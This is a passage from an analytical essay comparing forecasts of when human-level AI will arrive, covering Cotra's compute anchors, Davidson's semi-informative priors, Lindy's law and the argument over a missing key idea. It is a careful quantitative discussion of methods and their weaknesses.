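In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, and this one does concern the blueprint. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient the methods of 2020 were than a brain, and settled on a factor of roughly 300. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000. But even at her slow rate of 1.3-fold a year, methods would have become 190 times more efficient over those 20 years, so the same factor could not have been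 right in both years. To know how far the methods of 2020 fell short, Cotra would have needed some idea of what a sufficient method looks like.

The forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate. Alexander quotes the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who complained that Cotra had used fixed values instead of ranges for important rates. Varying efficiency from 1.3-fold to threefold would have spread the simplified forecast across 2033 to 2042, even without any uncertainty about brains.

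Alexander thinks the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, since scaling laws have mostly held. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first. Alexander credits this argument with pointing to earlier dates, although deep learning itself sped up.

Other readers think Alexander understates the objection. In 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and the time horizons that METR measures started to grow faster. By one estimate, GPT-5 took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress therefore came from a change that Cotra's training-compute curve did not describe. Whether that change counts as a new paradigm depends largely on how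 the term is defined, but a forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed it.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast when a program would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He ignored how AI works and imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and afterwards heard only how much effort people were putting in and that they had not yet succeeded.

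In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first year, the forecaster puts that chance at 1/(b + 1), where a larger b means a harder problem. Each failure is a reason to lower the estimate, and after k failures it is 1/(b + k + 1). To get the chance that the next m years all fail after n failures so far, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure:

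(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

Each top after the first cancels the bottom before it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of success within m more years is therefore

m / (b + n + m)

At the start, when n is 0, the chance of success within b years is one half. So b is also the forecaster's original median estimate of how long the project will take.

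Davidson estimated the chance of success in the 16 years from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, after 64 years of failure. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic rule sets b at 1, which gives 16/81, or 20 per cent. Davidson rejected this because it implied that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. He preferred an initial yearly chance of 1 in 300, which makes b 299 and lowers the estimate to 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

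The table shows how his forecast for 2036 changes with the initial chance and the year counting starts. By 1650 philosophers were trying to represent reasoning with symbols, and computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around 2000.

| Initial yearly chance | b | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
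| 1 in 300 | 299 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The starting year has little effect unless b is small. The forecast depends almost entirely on b, which Davidson had to choose by comparing AI with other projects. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out goals that were never reached. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson calls all of these arguments weak and considers the conjectures the least relevant.

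His model is more useful against the common sceptical argument that decades without human-level AI are a reason to expect many more. If the initial chance was 1 in 300, 64 failures reduce it only to 1 in 364. Anyone who expected a long project from the start should not be surprised that it has been long. A very low forecast therefore has to depend mainly on an initial judgment that the problem was extremely hard, not on the failures since.

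Past failures count for more if the forecaster also allows that human-level AI may be impossible. If the initial chance of impossibility is 20 per cent and b is 1, as in Laplace's rule, 64 failures raise that chance to 94 per cent, because the forecaster otherwise expected AI to be easy. The chance of success by 2036 drops to about 1 per cent. With b at 99, a more pessimistic starting assumption, the chance of impossibility rises only to 29 per cent, and the chance of success by 2036 is higher, at 6 per cent.

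Davidson also measured effort in researchers' working years and in computing power, instead of calendar years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have both been growing fast, so the years to 2036 contain more trials than the same number of past years. His central estimate rose to 8 per cent when he counted working years and 15 per cent when he counted computing power. After combining the versions, he settled on about 8 per cent, within a range of 1 to 18 per cent.

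He also tried a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, without knowing how many remain. This is the same problem as in the argument about missing blueprints, where the number of terms in the sum is unknown. In the early decades, this version gives a much lower chance of success than the simple model, because nobody could have finished all the steps yet. Later, the two models' estimates are within a factor of two of each other, because only one step may be left by then. Not knowing the number of steps is therefore a reason to make the forecast wider, but after 64 years it isn't a strong reason to make it later.

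The method's great weakness is that the isolated forecaster lacks relevant evidence. If 2026 ends without human-level AI, the formula with b at 299 gives a 10/379 chance, or 2.6 per cent, of achieving it by 2036. That is lower than the 2020 figure because fewer years remain and more have passed without success. The calculation ignores the progress AI has made since 2020. Davidson meant his result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, which now matters far more than the starting point.

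### Lindy's law

Alexander's method is the same formula with b set to 0, so the chance of a change within m years is m/(n + m). This is Lindy's law. The median wait equals n, the time so far, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the wait will be less than a third of that time.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander compares two geysers. A visitor who knows only that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago should expect only the second to erupt within the hour. Alexander recommends this way of estimating from elapsed time for people who regard AI progress as a complete mystery. By this method, if the current trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it will end within two more is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

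The answer depends on what the forecaster counts as the start.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Large-scale training, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 | 50% |

The last row is awkward for Alexander because he says to start counting from the last time the trend changed shape, and his own review of Cotra's forecast identifies such a change in 2024. But a change need not be a slowdown, and the one in 2024 was an acceleration.

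The choice of b matters just as much. Someone who thinks technological trends typically last about ten years could set b at 10, which cuts the 22 per cent to 11. A low probability also offers little assurance in a single case. By 1995 the triple product of tokamaks had been rising for 26 years, so by Lindy's law it had a 7 per cent chance of stalling within two years, but it stalled at once.

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, uses the rule to estimate when new inventions will come. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old. If human-level AI needs another idea as important, the rule gives a median wait of nine years and a 25 per cent chance that the idea will come within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance that the idea will come within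 about five.

His own list of landmarks suggests a longer wait for the larger idea. The landmark before modern deep learning is the multi-layer network of 1967, 43 years earlier. Setting b at 43 lowers the chance of an equally large idea within five years from 24 per cent to 8. Alexander answers that the number of researchers has grown enormously and that AI systems are starting to help them. That is a good reason to expect shorter gaps than in the past, but it relies on information about the causes of progress, which Lindy's law was supposed to make unnecessary.

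### The case for a missing idea

Many sceptics accept that today's trends will continue for a while but deny that they lead to human-level AI. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may use deep learning but will not be language models, and Marcus thinks deep learning must be combined with something else.

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is the best evidence for a missing idea, because it uses at least one powerful learning method that nobody knows how to write down. It contains something like 100 million similar units, and the instructions for growing it fit into a fairly small genome. People have used this one kind of brain to learn farming, programming and rocketry without needing a new design for each. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex learns, and nobody has turned any of them into a program with human abilities.

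Some who find this persuasive expect the missing method to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. If so, Cotra's anchors are far too high, the hardware has been good enough for years, and the date depends only on when somebody has the idea, so nobody could predict it from a graph of effective computing. They tend to expect human-level AI in 5 to 25 years, so they do not think a missing idea necessarily means a long wait.

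Other forecasts do depend on a view about design. One sceptic argued in October 2025 that the chance of human-level AI within seven years was well below 0.1 per cent. On this view, language models cannot handle problems unlike those in their training data, nobody knows what will replace them, and the replacement would take more than seven years to get from a first paper to a working system.

The estimate of 0.1 per cent over seven years is far too low. To get it from Davidson's formula, b has to be almost 7,000, which implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected the project to take about 7,000 years. The history of language models is also evidence against the claim about development time. The first transformer appeared in 2017, and eight years later transformer-based systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the sceptic's evidence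 is also out of date, such as AI scores of under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

The lack of a crucial idea would undermine Cotra's central estimate, which assumes that human-level AI will use computing power much as current systems do. It would not affect Davidson's model, because missing an idea is one of the ordinary reasons why a year of research fails. Lindy's law could still be used to estimate how long a trend is likely to last, but that estimate would not help if the trend does not lead to human-level AI.

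Alexander replies that the idea may come soon and leave the trend intact. Scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and companies already have the data centres. He expects them to keep enlarging language models for as long as this works. When it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying alternatives that researchers have already proposed, then continue progressing from the same level at about the same rate. Chipmakers kept their trend going in much the same way.

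The weak point is the assumption that a suitable alternative will be available. Alexander's other essay gives the airspeed record as a counterexample. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the last reached its limit, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. AI companies have plenty of reason to pay, but funding does not guarantee that they will find a new method. And if language models stopped improving, forecasters would lose their main evidence for expecting human-level AI soon.

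Even if human-level AI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, cheaper computation could help people find it. By one rough estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030. Far more people can therefore try unusual ideas at that scale than could ten years ago. This is Kokotajlo's argument from aircraft engines, and it works only if these experimenters can find the missing idea.

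### Current estimates and what divides them

In February 2026 Alexander wrote that serious estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In November 2025 Sutskever gave an estimate of "5 to 20" years, which covers almost the same range as Alexander's.

Part of the spread comes from people forecasting different events, so two people could agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2032 and still give dates ten years apart. Davidson's definition covers virtually every cognitive task and includes a limit on cost. Cotra's definition is based on AI's effect on the world, which also depends on how quickly people adopt it. Some commentators say that language models already qualify because they can attempt almost any intellectual task, while others want a system that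 can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. A model that proves famous theorems but falls short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff would pass some of these tests and fail others.

Even a bet can be misleading about when someone expects advanced AI. *Biological Anchors* mentions the even odds Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan on 2030 as a hint of how soon he expected it. But the bet was about whether AI would have ended the world by then, which requires much more than human-level ability.

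Some of the remaining disagreements are about the missing blueprint. If somebody published a working design tomorrow, engineers could calculate how much computing power it needs. That would settle the arguments over brains, nematodes and Moravec's supercomputer, as well as the argument about whether language models are enough.

Other disputes would remain even if forecasters knew the design. Cotra's most serious mistake in 2020 was misjudging how fast researchers were improving the methods they already had, and knowing the design would not have prevented it. Forecasters would also still disagree about how much companies will spend on data centres, and about whether a system that does most jobs but not all of them counts as human-level.

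Forecasters can choose b without a design, but they disagree about it because they disagree about which earlier inventions AI resembles. Even a rough description of the missing idea would help them choose, as one helped the researchers who forecast geothermal costs.
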